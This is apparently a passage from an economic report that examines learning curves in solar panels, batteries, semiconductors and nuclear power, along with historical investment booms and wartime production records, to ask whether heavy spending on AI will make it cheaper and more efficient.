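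Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, found that cumulative capacity accounted for 98.5% of the variation in panel prices (both on logarithmic scales). But forecasts varied widely depending on the price data used. One survey of prices gave a learning rate of 26% and another gave 17%. If the industry grew by 15% a year, panels would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 at the higher rate and in 2067 at the lower.

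Nemet then estimated how much each physical change had contributed. Between 1980 and 2001, larger factories accounted for 43% of the fall in cost, more efficient panels for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%. Routine production experience explained these changes poorly. Manufacturers built larger factories because they expected demand to grow. Silicon became cheaper largely because of the computer chip industry. Of the 16 advances in laboratory cell efficiency since 1980, university and government programs made 10, although they produced almost none of the world's panels.

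Prices can be very misleading, as they were in the 1970s. Panel prices fell by about two thirds from 1975 to 1979, but the physical changes Nemet measured explained less than half of the fall. In these years the main use of panels shifted from satellites to equipment on the ground. Satellite operators had paid more than twice as much per watt, partly because their panels had to work for 20 years without maintenance. Nemet calculated that the change in customers could explain most of the rest of the fall. Buyers were getting less durable panels, and sellers may also have been earning thinner margins.

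Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, avoided part of this problem by studying production costs rather than prices. Their cost model amounts to this:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

The costs on top are those of one panel, and yield is the share of production that passes inspection. Because several parts of the formula changed at once, and they multiply one another, the effects of changing each part alone don't add up to the total. Kavlak and colleagues therefore gave each change a share according to its logarithm. Panel efficiency, for instance, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The suitable average cost over the period is about $12.30 per watt, so the contribution of efficiency is:

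12.30 × ln(13/8) = about $6 per watt

That is 24% of the total fall of $25. The table gives the share for each change in the model. A wafer is the thin slice of silicon used to make a solar cell.

| Change | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
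| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Materials account for about half of the fall in solar panel costs over the whole period. Larger factories mattered little before 2001 but became the largest source of savings afterward, when the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of panels a year.

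Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% of the cost savings before 2001 to larger factories, far below Nemet's 43%. They assumed that only part of the cost depends on factory size, and they counted savings on materials that Nemet had left out. They also put the typical plant at 1 megawatt, while Nemet put average output in 1980 at 0.125 megawatts per plant. Starting from a larger plant leaves much less growth in plant size to explain the savings. The influence of scale in this period is therefore very uncertain.

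Kavlak and colleagues then sorted the changes by the kind of activity behind them. They credited 59% of the cost fall over the whole period to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning-by-doing, meaning small improvements from routine production. The sorting involves judgment. For example, they attributed better yield to learning-by-doing and larger wafers to research, although production experience may also have helped make wafers larger. When they tried other plausible assignments, research still contributed the most.

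Although learning-by-doing accounts for only a small share of the fall in cost, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar electricity, were behind about 60% of the fall. They added the contributions of scale and learning-by-doing to half the contribution of research, assuming that private companies did half of the effective research and did it because of the market. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about a third. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this kind of accounting overlooks chance meetings of people and events without which solar panels would probably still be expensive.

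Rapid growth also caused a silicon shortage, which raised the price of this important input for several years. Solar manufacturers had long used silicon that chipmakers rejected, but around 2006 their demand overtook the chip industry's and silicon prices surged. Producers responded by adding capacity, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001.

Building larger factories can't keep cutting the cost of solar panels at the same pace. In the model by Kavlak and colleagues, a tenfold larger factory cuts factory costs per panel by 46%. Those costs made up 35% of the total in 2012, so the panel would be 16% cheaper overall.

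### What solar subsidies did to innovation

Solar subsidies show more directly how market size affects innovation, because governments created much of the demand for panels. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models competition among 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the world market for conventional panels. In the model, a company can pay a fixed sum, estimated at $109 million, to make its panels more efficient. This lowers its cost per watt, and the total savings grow with sales, so the model assumes that a larger market gives companies more reason to innovate.

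Gerarden estimates that without subsidies to buyers, solar panel sales from 2010 to 2015 would have been 51% lower even if production costs had followed the same path. When the model also includes the effect of a smaller market on innovation, sales are 78% lower and prices fall only about a third as far.

The second estimate depends on a large extrapolation. Gerarden could observe innovation only in panel efficiency, which explains 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, and assumed that subsidies sped up all other cost reductions in the same proportion. Gerarden calls the result "somewhat speculative". Innovation adds about 4% to the estimated benefits of the subsidies when only efficiency gains are counted, but more than doubles them when the extrapolation is included.

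The data also don't show companies investing more when demand was high. Gerarden searched for the conditions that best predicted when a company would invest, and the search selected the efficiency of the company and of its competitors, but no measure of demand. The response to subsidies therefore comes largely from the assumption that companies pursue future profits. That assumption is reasonable, and a small sample could easily hide an effect of demand, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

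In Gerarden's model, German subsidies led to innovation that increased panel sales, and 86% of that increase took place outside Germany. Manufacturers sell worldwide, so German spending made panels cheaper in other countries too.

### Lithium-ion batteries

The price of lithium-ion battery cells has fallen by about 97% since their commercial launch in 1991. In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the method from the solar study to one common type of cell. They estimate that its production cost fell from $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. They attribute 54% of the fall to research, 30% to economies of scale, 2% to learning-by-doing and the rest to other causes.

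The largest share of the savings, 38%, came from fitting more charge into a cell of the same size. A cell that stores more energy spreads the cost of its casing and assembly over more kilowatt-hours. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed another 18%. More than 90% of the research contribution came from chemistry and materials science rather than design changes such as thinner metal foils.

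Research remained the main source of cost reductions long after batteries had reached the market, although MIT News reports that some analysts had expected its contribution to shrink by then. Much of the later research took place inside companies that were already selling batteries, so revenue from a growing market could pay for it.

The similar results for solar panels and batteries are not fully independent, because the two studies share a method and a lead researcher, Jessika Trancik. Both also define research broadly, to include experimental production lines, and learning-by-doing narrowly. A study that counted work on those lines as production experience would attribute more of the cost decline to learning-by-doing. Under either definition, someone had to run experiments, and just making more of the same product would have saved little.

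### Semiconductors

The chip industry has needed more and more research to keep up a steady rate of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found growing research effort and falling output per researcher across a range of US industries, products and companies. According to the blog Nintil, a later study using the same method found this pattern outside the United States too.

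Progress continued because the amount of research kept growing. It increased 18-fold in a little more than four decades, or about 7% a year. Density doubled about 21 times in that period while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of research. Tadepalli's central estimate of the same ratio for AI is close to 1. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one measures density and the other algorithmic efficiency, but ideas can clearly become much harder to find while the returns to research stay high.

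Chip research also grew far more slowly than AI research has. If chip research had stopped growing, the formula from growth theory implies that the rate of progress would have halved in about 15 years, assuming that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. The same calculation for AI gives little more than a year, so AI progress depends much more on continued growth in research than chip progress did.

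Spending had to grow along with staff. Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, is that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the combined effect of many separate technologies, each of which improves quickly for a while and then levels off. To keep the long-run trend smooth, companies had to pay for each new technique before the previous one stopped improving.

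### Nuclear power

In some countries, nuclear reactors became more expensive as more of them were built. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that construction costs in France rose substantially, even after adjusting for inflation. This was surprising because France's central planning, stable regulation and highly standardized designs should have helped builders learn.

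Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that later U.S. nuclear plants of a given design cost more than the first. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as supervising labor rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explains only part of the increase. On recent projects, workers' hourly output was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

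Rising costs may not be inherent in nuclear power. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and reports much milder cost increases in many places and falling costs in some, including South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had hidden part of the true cost and included misleading data on early demonstration reactors. One dispute is over its cost measure, which leaves out interest during construction, a heavy expense when a project runs late. These objections weaken the case that nuclear costs can fall, but the differences between countries still suggest that how a country builds reactors affects their cost.

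Energy forecasts reflect this history. In an earlier version of their work, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) found that a nuclear-led transition would be far more expensive than a rapid move to renewable energy.

The most obvious difference between reactors and solar panels is unit size. A typical solar factory in 2012 made more than 3 million panels a year, while the entire French program that Grubler studied consisted of 58 reactors. A panel maker can test a change on one batch and apply it to the next, whereas a reactor builder may wait years to use a lesson, on a different site and with a different workforce.

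Standardization helps only if the design stays the same long enough for builders to repeat it. France interrupted that repetition twice by moving to larger reactors. Regulation can have a similar effect when new rules force changes to a plant already under construction. Regulation clearly raised some costs, but the findings on supervision and productivity show that ordinary construction problems also mattered.

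### Chips, data centers and software

AI chips resemble solar cells in that factories make both in large numbers from silicon wafers, every copy of a design is the same, and engineers can use what they learn from one batch in the next. But designers replace leading AI chips every few years, so manufacturers have little time to build up the experience with a single fixed design that Wright described. Chip factories are already enormous, which may limit the kind of savings from scale that made solar panels cheaper after 2001.

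Data centers fall somewhere in between. Each is a large construction project on a particular site and needs permits, local workers and a grid connection. The bottlenecks in grid equipment and gas turbines that the BIS and the IEA describe could delay it, much as late deliveries delay a power station. But a data center contains thousands of similar machines, and its safety rules are far less strict than a reactor's. Its operator can also install better chips in an existing building, so the cost of computation can fall even if construction becomes more expensive.

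Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so software has no production line to improve. Better algorithms come from research, as better battery chemistry did, so the share of cost declines that the solar and battery studies attribute to research is more relevant here than the share they attribute to learning-by-doing. Those studies suggest that spending on AI will make software more efficient to the extent that it pays for experiments, and that serving more customers with the same methods will improve efficiency little.

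An experience curve can still be drawn for software, but it does not show whether extra computation led to better algorithms. Both have grown exponentially, so the same curve would appear even if the extra computation had contributed nothing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and Epoch AI puts the growth in training computation at fivefold a year. Together, these figures give a b of ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 and a learning rate of 38%, almost twice that of solar panels.

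## Past investment booms in railways, electricity, telecoms and computing

Several earlier technologies attracted investment on a scale comparable to AI's, but the timing of their efficiency gains differed. Railways became more productive mainly after the heaviest construction was over. Electricity transformed factories about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Optical fiber and computers, by contrast, improved unusually fast during the boom of the late 1990s. Users eventually paid much less for all of these technologies, but part of the fall in telecoms prices came from overbuilding and bankruptcy rather than greater efficiency.

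### How large the booms were

The British railway mania of the 1840s was the largest of these booms relative to the economy. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts British railway investment in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP. For American railroads, the historian Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives 2% to 3% of GDP for the boom of the 1870s, while the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited in an Advisor Perspectives column (2025), gives 6%. The two estimates may cover different years or kinds of spending. Kedrosky puts telecoms investment at 1% of GDP at its peak, and Epoch AI gives a similar figure for US computing infrastructure in 2000.

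| Boom | Peak investment as a share of GDP | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1839 | 2.0% | Odlyzko |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| US railroads, 1870s | 2%–3% | Ahamed |
| US railroads, overall peak | 6% | Kedrosky, in Advisor Perspectives |
| US telecoms, around 2000 | 1% | Kedrosky, in Advisor Perspectives |
| US computing infrastructure, 2000 | 1% | Epoch AI |

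Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier investment booms at 2% to 5% of GDP. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s exceeded that range. Telecoms and computing each peaked below it, and reach 2% only when added together. AI investment, at 1.8% of US GDP this year, is already larger than either was. Electrification took several decades, and its peak year is harder to identify.

Britain in the 1840s is also the only one of these cases where one technology clearly took about half of a country's investment. By Odlyzko's figures, railways accounted for £43.9 million of the £88 million that Britain invested in 1847, and for more than 40% of investment in every year from 1846 to 1849. Investment outside the railways also rose, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, and total investment rose from 6% of GDP to 15%. If a very large share of investment were enough to speed up efficiency gains,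 British railways should have made fast gains in the late 1840s.

### British railways

Parliament authorized 805 miles of new railway in 1844 and 4,538 miles in 1846. The network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850. Construction took several years, so it continued long after share prices had begun to fall. According to Odlyzko, companies had spent so much by then that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

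The best measure of efficiency for this period is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of capital, labor and other inputs combined. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that it grew on British railways by 1.9% a year from 1830 to 1850, 3.5% from 1850 to 1870 and 1.0% from 1870 to 1910. The fastest gains therefore came in the two decades after the railway mania of the 1840s. A revised series in *Total Factor Productivity Growth On Britain's Railways, 1852-1912* (Crafts, Mills and Mulatu, 2005) starts after the mania and shows trend growth slowing from 2.3% a year in the 1850s to 1.1% by the early 1880s.

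Much of the gain after 1850 probably came from traffic filling lines that companies had built too early. A railway that doubles its traffic on existing lines looks far more productive even if its technology hasn't changed. In the revised series, output per unit of capital rose by 87% between 1852 and 1870, but output per worker rose by only 11%. Better signals, brakes and engines also contributed by helping companies run more trains on the same track.

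Overbuilding hurt the railway companies without making freight much cheaper. Between 1845 and 1848 the network more than doubled, but revenue rose by only 61%, so revenue per mile fell by 27%. Estimates that Crafts and colleagues compiled put the average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile at 1.65 pence in 1847 and 1.58 pence in 1852, a fall of 4%, which was slightly less than the general fall in wholesale prices. The charge then dropped to 1.14 pence by 1871. These averages depend on the mix of cargo and on rough estimates of how far goods traveled, but they show no collapse in price after the mania. A surplus line in one county was of little use to a shipper in another, and Crafts and colleagues describe an industry that later had massive barriers to entry and tacit collusion.

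Shippers and passengers gained a national railway network, but most investors in the 1840s lost money. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, which had once reached £120, stood at £20 in 1849. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), however, describes the earlier British mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors.

Some economists think society needs investment manias because inventors and entrepreneurs, expecting others to copy their best ideas, would otherwise invest too little (Harford, 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*). The same article quotes the historian William Quinn, who replies that the railway mania left Britain with a badly designed network that has caused problems ever since. Rival companies often proposed two or more lines between the same towns. A boom can therefore pay for useful infrastructure and still get less from each pound than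 a slower program would have.

### American railroads

The American record is longer and includes several building booms. Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, reconstructed output, labor, capital and fuel for about every tenth year. New track lowers measured productivity during a boom because it counts as an input before it carries much traffic. Fishlow therefore also calculated productivity with capital input rising and falling with output, so that little-used track doesn't lower the result. The table gives annual growth rates derived from both versions.

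| Period | Productivity growth per year | With capital in proportion to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1849–1859 (rapid building) | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1859–1870 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 1870–1880 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 1880–1890 (rapid building) | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1890–1900 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1910 | 1.4% | 0.3% |

In the unadjusted figures, productivity grew more slowly in the 1850s and 1880s, when railroads were expanding fastest, than in the decade after each. The adjustment reverses this for the 1880s but not the 1850s. Fishlow thinks the adjustment removes too much, because some inventions did save capital. The figures also split the boom that ended in the financial panic of 1873 between two periods. On this evidence, rapid construction had no consistent effect on the pace of technical progress.

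Railroad construction helped to spread at least one important invention, the steel rail. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted steel rails in the 1860s, and they made up almost 30% of American track in 1880 and 80% in 1890. They lasted more than ten times as long as iron rails and could bear heavier trains. Fishlow calculated that with iron rails, the railroads of 1910 would have spent almost $200 million a year on replacements instead of less than $17 million. Air brakes spread much more slowly, which Fishlow attributes to how little money they saved the companies. They were available from 1869, but fewer than a tenth of freight cars had them in 1890, and Congress eventually had to require them.

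The size of the industry also mattered. As the railroads grew, some ironworks began to specialize in rails, and engineers formed associations and published a large technical literature. In 1881 American mills were making rails in 119 different patterns. After a committee of engineers reported in 1893, three quarters of rails soon followed a common standard. These are market-size effects of the kind Schmookler described, and they depended on a large industry rather than a sudden rise in spending.

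Rail freight rates fell because the railroads' costs fell. The rate per ton-mile dropped from 7.5 cents in 1839 to 0.75 cents in 1910, and after adjusting for general prices it ended at little more than a tenth of its starting level. Productivity rose more than elevenfold over the same years, enough to explain the whole decline. The railroads' customers gained the most. Many investors did badly, especially in the 1870s. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), companies that had borrowed heavily ran out of buyers for their bonds in that decade and went bankrupt.

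### Electricity

Electrification shows that a technology can improve long before its users benefit fully. In the United States, electricity gave its main boost to growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, according to an estimate by the economist Paul David that Crafts cites. David used this history in *The dynamo and the computer* (1990) to explain why heavy spending on computers had done so little for measured productivity.

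David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that the productivity of American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Factory owners had been slow to change because their existing buildings and machines still worked. Many attached an electric motor to the old system of shafts and belts, so that one motor drove a whole group of machines. In the 1920s more of them built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could use lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

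The gains in power generation came earlier and were more directly linked to investment. David and Wright attribute rapid efficiency gains between 1910 and 1920 to large central power plants and to longer transmission lines, which let each plant serve a wider area. The price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, mainly because generation cost less. This is one of the better historical examples of heavy investment lowering costs, but the savings came from economies of scale and also required political changes that freed utilities from control by individual towns.

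Electrification helped raise manufacturers' productivity in the 1920s, but it wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to reorganize work and keep experienced staff. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other.

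The delay matters for AI mainly because it can make users' productivity a misleading measure of how quickly AI is improving or getting cheaper. A company may take years to reorganize its work around AI, and its productivity could then jump even if AI had stopped getting cheaper. AI could also be improving quickly now without much effect on its users' productivity.

### Telecoms

In telecoms, a large technical gain and a large surplus of capacity arrived at almost the same time. Early optical systems sent one signal down each fiber as pulses of light, but wavelength multiplexing sends many at once, each in a slightly different color. Good systems in the mid-1990s could send 16 signals of 2.5 gigabits per second, or 40 gigabits in all. By 2000 the best could send about 80 signals of 10 gigabits, or 800 in all. Capacity per fiber had grown about twentyfold in four years, and the next tenfold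 increase took roughly another decade.

Technical progress was therefore fastest during the boom. But researchers developed the optical amplifier, which makes multiplexing practical over long distances, in the late 1980s, before the boom began. The boom probably sped up the work of turning the amplifier into better products, because carriers were buying so much equipment. After the crash, carriers had plenty of idle fiber, so they had less reason to pay for more capacity on each strand.

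Overbuilding also lowered prices, but through investors' losses rather than gains in efficiency. Suppose a fiber route costs $1 billion and its owner wants to recover that over ten years. If the route carries one signal, that signal must bring in $100 million a year before interest. Multiplexing equipment that costs $10 million a year and allows 16 signals cuts this to about $7 million per signal. Now suppose the owner goes bankrupt and a new company buys the route for $200 million. It needs to recover only $20 million a year plus the cost of the equipment, or about $2 million per signal. The first cut, to $7 million, is a gain in efficiency that anyone who builds a new route can also have. The further cut to $2 million is possible only because the old owner and its lenders took a loss, and a new route still costs $1 billion.

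In 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of fiber-optic lines. Executives at WorldCom, then one of the biggest telecoms companies, had said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was closer to doubling once a year. Some spare fiber made sense, because adding fibers to an open trench costs little. Multiplexing, which let each fiber carry much more traffic, also added to the surplus by reducing the number of fibers carriers needed.

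Some of the spending had no effect on technology. Odlyzko notes that the new American long-distance fiber networks and the European auctions of mobile spectrum each cost on the order of $100 billion. The fiber networks were physical assets that later owners could use, while the auctions mostly transferred money from telecoms companies to governments for the right to use certain radio frequencies.

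Internet users and the companies that served them gained from cheap capacity for years because fiber lasts for decades. A surplus of AI chips would be worth less, since newer chips soon make old ones uneconomic. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares the two booms, similarly argues that expensive, short-lived hardware is a larger share of the cost of AI than it was of fiber networks. If AI companies failed, users might get cheap computation for a few years, but keeping it cheap after that would require efficiency gains.

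### Computing

Computation was getting cheaper long before the dot-com boom and has kept getting cheaper since. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, or about 36% a year on average. Computers were a negligible part of the US economy in 1959. By 2000, computing infrastructure took about 1% of GDP, and after the dot-com crash its share fell to about 0.6%.

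Progress does seem to have sped up during the boom. Crafts reports how much productivity gains in making computers and related equipment added to growth in the US business sector, along with the industry's share of output. Dividing the contribution by the share gives the growth of productivity within the industry itself:

1974–1990: 0.27 / 1.4% = 19% a year

1991–1995: 0.41 / 1.9% = 22% a year

1996–2001: 0.77 / 2.5% = 31% a year

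Of these booms, this is the clearest case of efficiency gains speeding up during a surge in spending. However, economists infer such gains largely from falling quality-adjusted prices, so tougher competition and thinner profit margins could account for part of the acceleration. The shares are also so small that rounding matters. And the faster gains may have caused the surge in spending, because they give companies a reason to replace their computers sooner.

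After 2000, the cost of computation kept falling while investment in computing shrank relative to the economy, so rapid efficiency gains did not need a rising investment share. US spending on computing still grew roughly in line with general inflation, from about $100 billion in 2000 (1% of GDP) to about $175 billion in 2024 (0.6%). Chipmakers also sold to the rest of the world and, as the record of Moore's law shows, kept increasing their research. Efficiency gains in AI could therefore continue even if its share of investment fell, provided that research kept growing.

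Buyers of computers got most of the benefit, and many investors in internet companies lost heavily. Harford cites another estimate by Nordhaus that, across the US economy from 1948 to 2001, innovating companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas and almost all the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, it could become much cheaper for its users while the companies that paid for the boom earn poor returns.

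### Few cases and no control group

These cases are too few to show how much an investment boom usually changes the pace of progress. The telecoms and computing booms are hardly separate cases, since they took place in the same country and years and drew on some of the same technology. Historians also write most about spectacular booms that left something useful behind, and tend to write less about large investments in technology that soon became obsolete, although EconoFact gives one example, the canals that railways replaced.

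USC Marshall's *Why “Inefficient” AI Spending May Power Future Growth* describes a study by Mete Kılıç and Şelale Tüzel that covers almost 50 years and most listed US companies. About a fifth of the companies invested heavily even though their productivity was below the median. Each year, these companies had a 4% chance of a jump in performance, compared with 1.6% for a typical company. In these jumps, sales typically doubled and productivity rose by around 50% within a few years. The jumps were most common during technological transitions such as the internet boom of the late 1990s.

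The study supports the idea that apparently wasteful spending can lead to later gains. But managers who expect a breakthrough have good reason to invest before it happens, so the investment may not cause the breakthrough. Higher productivity at one company also doesn't mean its technology has become cheaper for everyone else.

No history shows how quickly the same technology would have improved with less money. Much of Europe planned its railways centrally instead of relying on a speculative boom, as Quinn points out, and still built extensive networks. Comparing these networks with Britain's still can't isolate the effect of the British mania, because engineers elsewhere could learn from British railways and buy British locomotives.

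## Natural experiments from war orders to chip export controls

People usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so cost records alone can't show whether high output lowered a technology's cost or the low cost raised output. A natural experiment can, because it changes spending or supply for reasons unrelated to the technology's costs. War, aging populations and new health policies have all raised demand in this way, and producers responded with more innovation, in some cases only after many years. US export controls instead cut Chinese AI developers off from the best chips. It is much less certain that this shortage made them more efficient.

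### Cause and effect in cost data

Suppose that progress in other industries cuts the cost of a product by 5% a year, whatever its makers do, and that buyers take 3% more of it for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows by 15% a year. An economist who plots cost against cumulative output will find an experience curve with this exponent:

b = 5 / 15 = 0.33

That is a learning rate of 21%, about the same as for solar panels. But in this example output grew only because the cost fell, and that growth did nothing to lower the cost, so a government that subsidized the product to make it cheaper would be wasting its money.

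To isolate the effect of output, researchers need a buyer whose orders don't depend on price. They also need orders that rise and fall, because if output grows steadily, its effect can't be separated from the effect of time. US military orders in the Second World War met both conditions fairly well.

### American war production

The United States made about two thirds of all the military equipment that both sides produced in World War II. Its defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and speed mattered more than price. Price was one of 12 official criteria for placing contracts in 1940. The March 1942 list had only three criteria, starting with speed of delivery, and price was not among them.

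Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used this episode to separate the effects of production experience and time. Wartime output rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling.

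The researchers estimated an equation of this form:

monthly change in log cost = −a − b × (monthly change in log cumulative output)

Here a is the fall in cost that comes with time, regardless of how much a factory produces, and b is the effect of experience. They applied the model to three sets of records: the labor needed per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products; and price indexes for contracts in branches of the War Department. The table shows the results from the 2020 version of the study, with b converted into a learning rate.

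| Records | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Monthly fall due to time | Time's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit cost by product | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Averaged over the three sets, experience and time each account for about half of the decline. This is good evidence that extra demand can lower costs, but the effect is small. Doubling cumulative output cut unit costs by only 4% to 7%, far less than the roughly 20% that ordinary experience curves suggest. At that rate, if a boom doubled cumulative output in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 40%, unit costs would end the year 2% to 4% lower than without the boom.

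The effect on labor is larger, but labor is only part of cost. A factory that buys more machines needs fewer hours of labor per unit, but that count leaves out the price of the machines. The labor records are also dominated by aircraft, which improved unusually fast.

Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, so their estimate for experience includes any research that grew along with output, as well as practice on the production line. After they allowed for experience and time, the rate of production in a given month made almost no difference, so the wartime savings don't seem to come from economies of scale.

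Some of the estimates are sensitive to assumptions. The researchers had to guess how much of each product factories had made before the war. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter, they assumed earlier experience equivalent to building 136 aircraft, a fifth of the 680 built during the war. Other plausible guesses raise the share of the savings attributed to time to as much as 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if the analysis allows each branch its own time trend, though the margin of error is wide. Price changes also varied widely by product. Prices rose for the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods that industry had long known how to make.

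Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI chips and models change often. AI may therefore gain less from repetition and more from research, and the wartime records don't separate the effects of the two.

### Aircraft plants short of capacity

Even a military that ignores prices may send its orders to the most productive factories. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) reports that this happened in the aircraft industry, where production lines that were already more productive in early 1944 had built more aircraft in total by the time Germany surrendered. A simple comparison of output and productivity would therefore overstate the gains from learning.

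Ilzetzki avoided the problem by using changes in military strategy. Early in the war, America's allies needed fighters. Once the United States joined, its plans for heavy bombing raised demand for bombers, and later operations in the Pacific and Italy required transport aircraft. Fighter orders surged again in 1943, when commanders realized that bombers needed escorts. For each production line, Ilzetzki predicted orders from the output of all other lines that made the same broad type of aircraft. For instance, a rise in bomber production nationwide predicts more orders for a given bomber line but does not indicate how well that line is run.

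The data come from monthly reports by 61 plants that built 83 models. A 1% increase in orders raised total factor productivity by about 0.5% after 12 months, with an error range of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. Output per hour of labor rose by the same amount. The productivity measure accounts for the number of shifts a plant worked, so the gain doesn't simply reflect machines running longer.

Plants that were short of capacity gained most. Ilzetzki divided plants by how intensively they used their equipment at the beginning of the war. A 1% increase in orders raised productivity by 0.50% in plants with less slack and by 0.27% in plants with more. In an earlier version of the study, Ilzetzki (2023) found a smaller average effect, about a third of a percent, but a similar gap between the two groups.

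These effects are much larger than those Lafond and colleagues found. If the average effect also held for large changes, a plant that received twice as many orders would be about 40% more productive a year later. Lafond and colleagues' labor records imply a gain of at most 16% from experience. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both use Army Air Forces records of aircraft production.

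They also differ on what caused the gains. Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative output mattered and current output didn't. In Ilzetzki's data, the effect of cumulative output faded quickly once the analysis allowed for current output. Ilzetzki warns that the two are hard to separate, because a plant that receives more orders soon has more experience. This matters for AI because high but constant spending could keep up the pressure to improve only if current demand drives efficiency.

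Ilzetzki's method also has weaknesses. A plain comparison of orders and later productivity shows almost no effect, with productivity only 0.02% higher for each 1% increase in orders. This is surprising, because sending orders to the best plants should make the comparison overstate the effect. One explanation is that officials also steered work toward areas with spare labor, where plants may have been less productive. Capacity shortages were not random either, since the busier plants were older, averaging 11 years compared with five. The gap between the two groups remained after Ilzetzki adjusted for age, but it became statistically uncertain with a measure of capacity that changed during the war.

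Overtime pay helps explain why a shortage of capacity would give a plant a stronger reason to pay for more efficient methods. Suppose a plant can build 100 aircraft a month in normal hours, at $50,000 in wages each, and overtime costs 50% more. A new method would cut the labor needed for each aircraft by a fifth. With 80 orders a month, the method saves $800,000. With 125 orders, the plant would need overtime for the last 25 aircraft, and its wage bill would be about $6.9 million. The new method lets it build all 125 in normal hours for $5 million, a saving of almost $1.9 million. That saving is 134% higher than with 80 orders, although the plant builds only 56% more aircraft.

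Pressure to deliver probably mattered even more than wages. The government reimbursed most aircraft makers for their costs and paid a fixed fee for each plane, so they gained little by saving money. But it expected them to meet ambitious schedules. In 1940 President Roosevelt set a wartime goal of 50,000 planes, which many people thought impossible. The industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

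Plants met these targets mainly by changing how they worked. Before the war, skilled workers built aircraft almost by hand. Ilzetzki searched newspapers and company reports for signs of mass production and found that nearly half of the plants had adopted it by the end of the war. The Glenn L. Martin company in Baltimore, for example, installed a conveyor belt that halved the labor needed for some parts of its bombers. Plants that had built more aircraft later adopted more of these methods, but only if they had been short of capacity. Manufacturers also sent more work to outside workshops and tried to reduce absences with measures such as childcare and prizes for perfect attendance.

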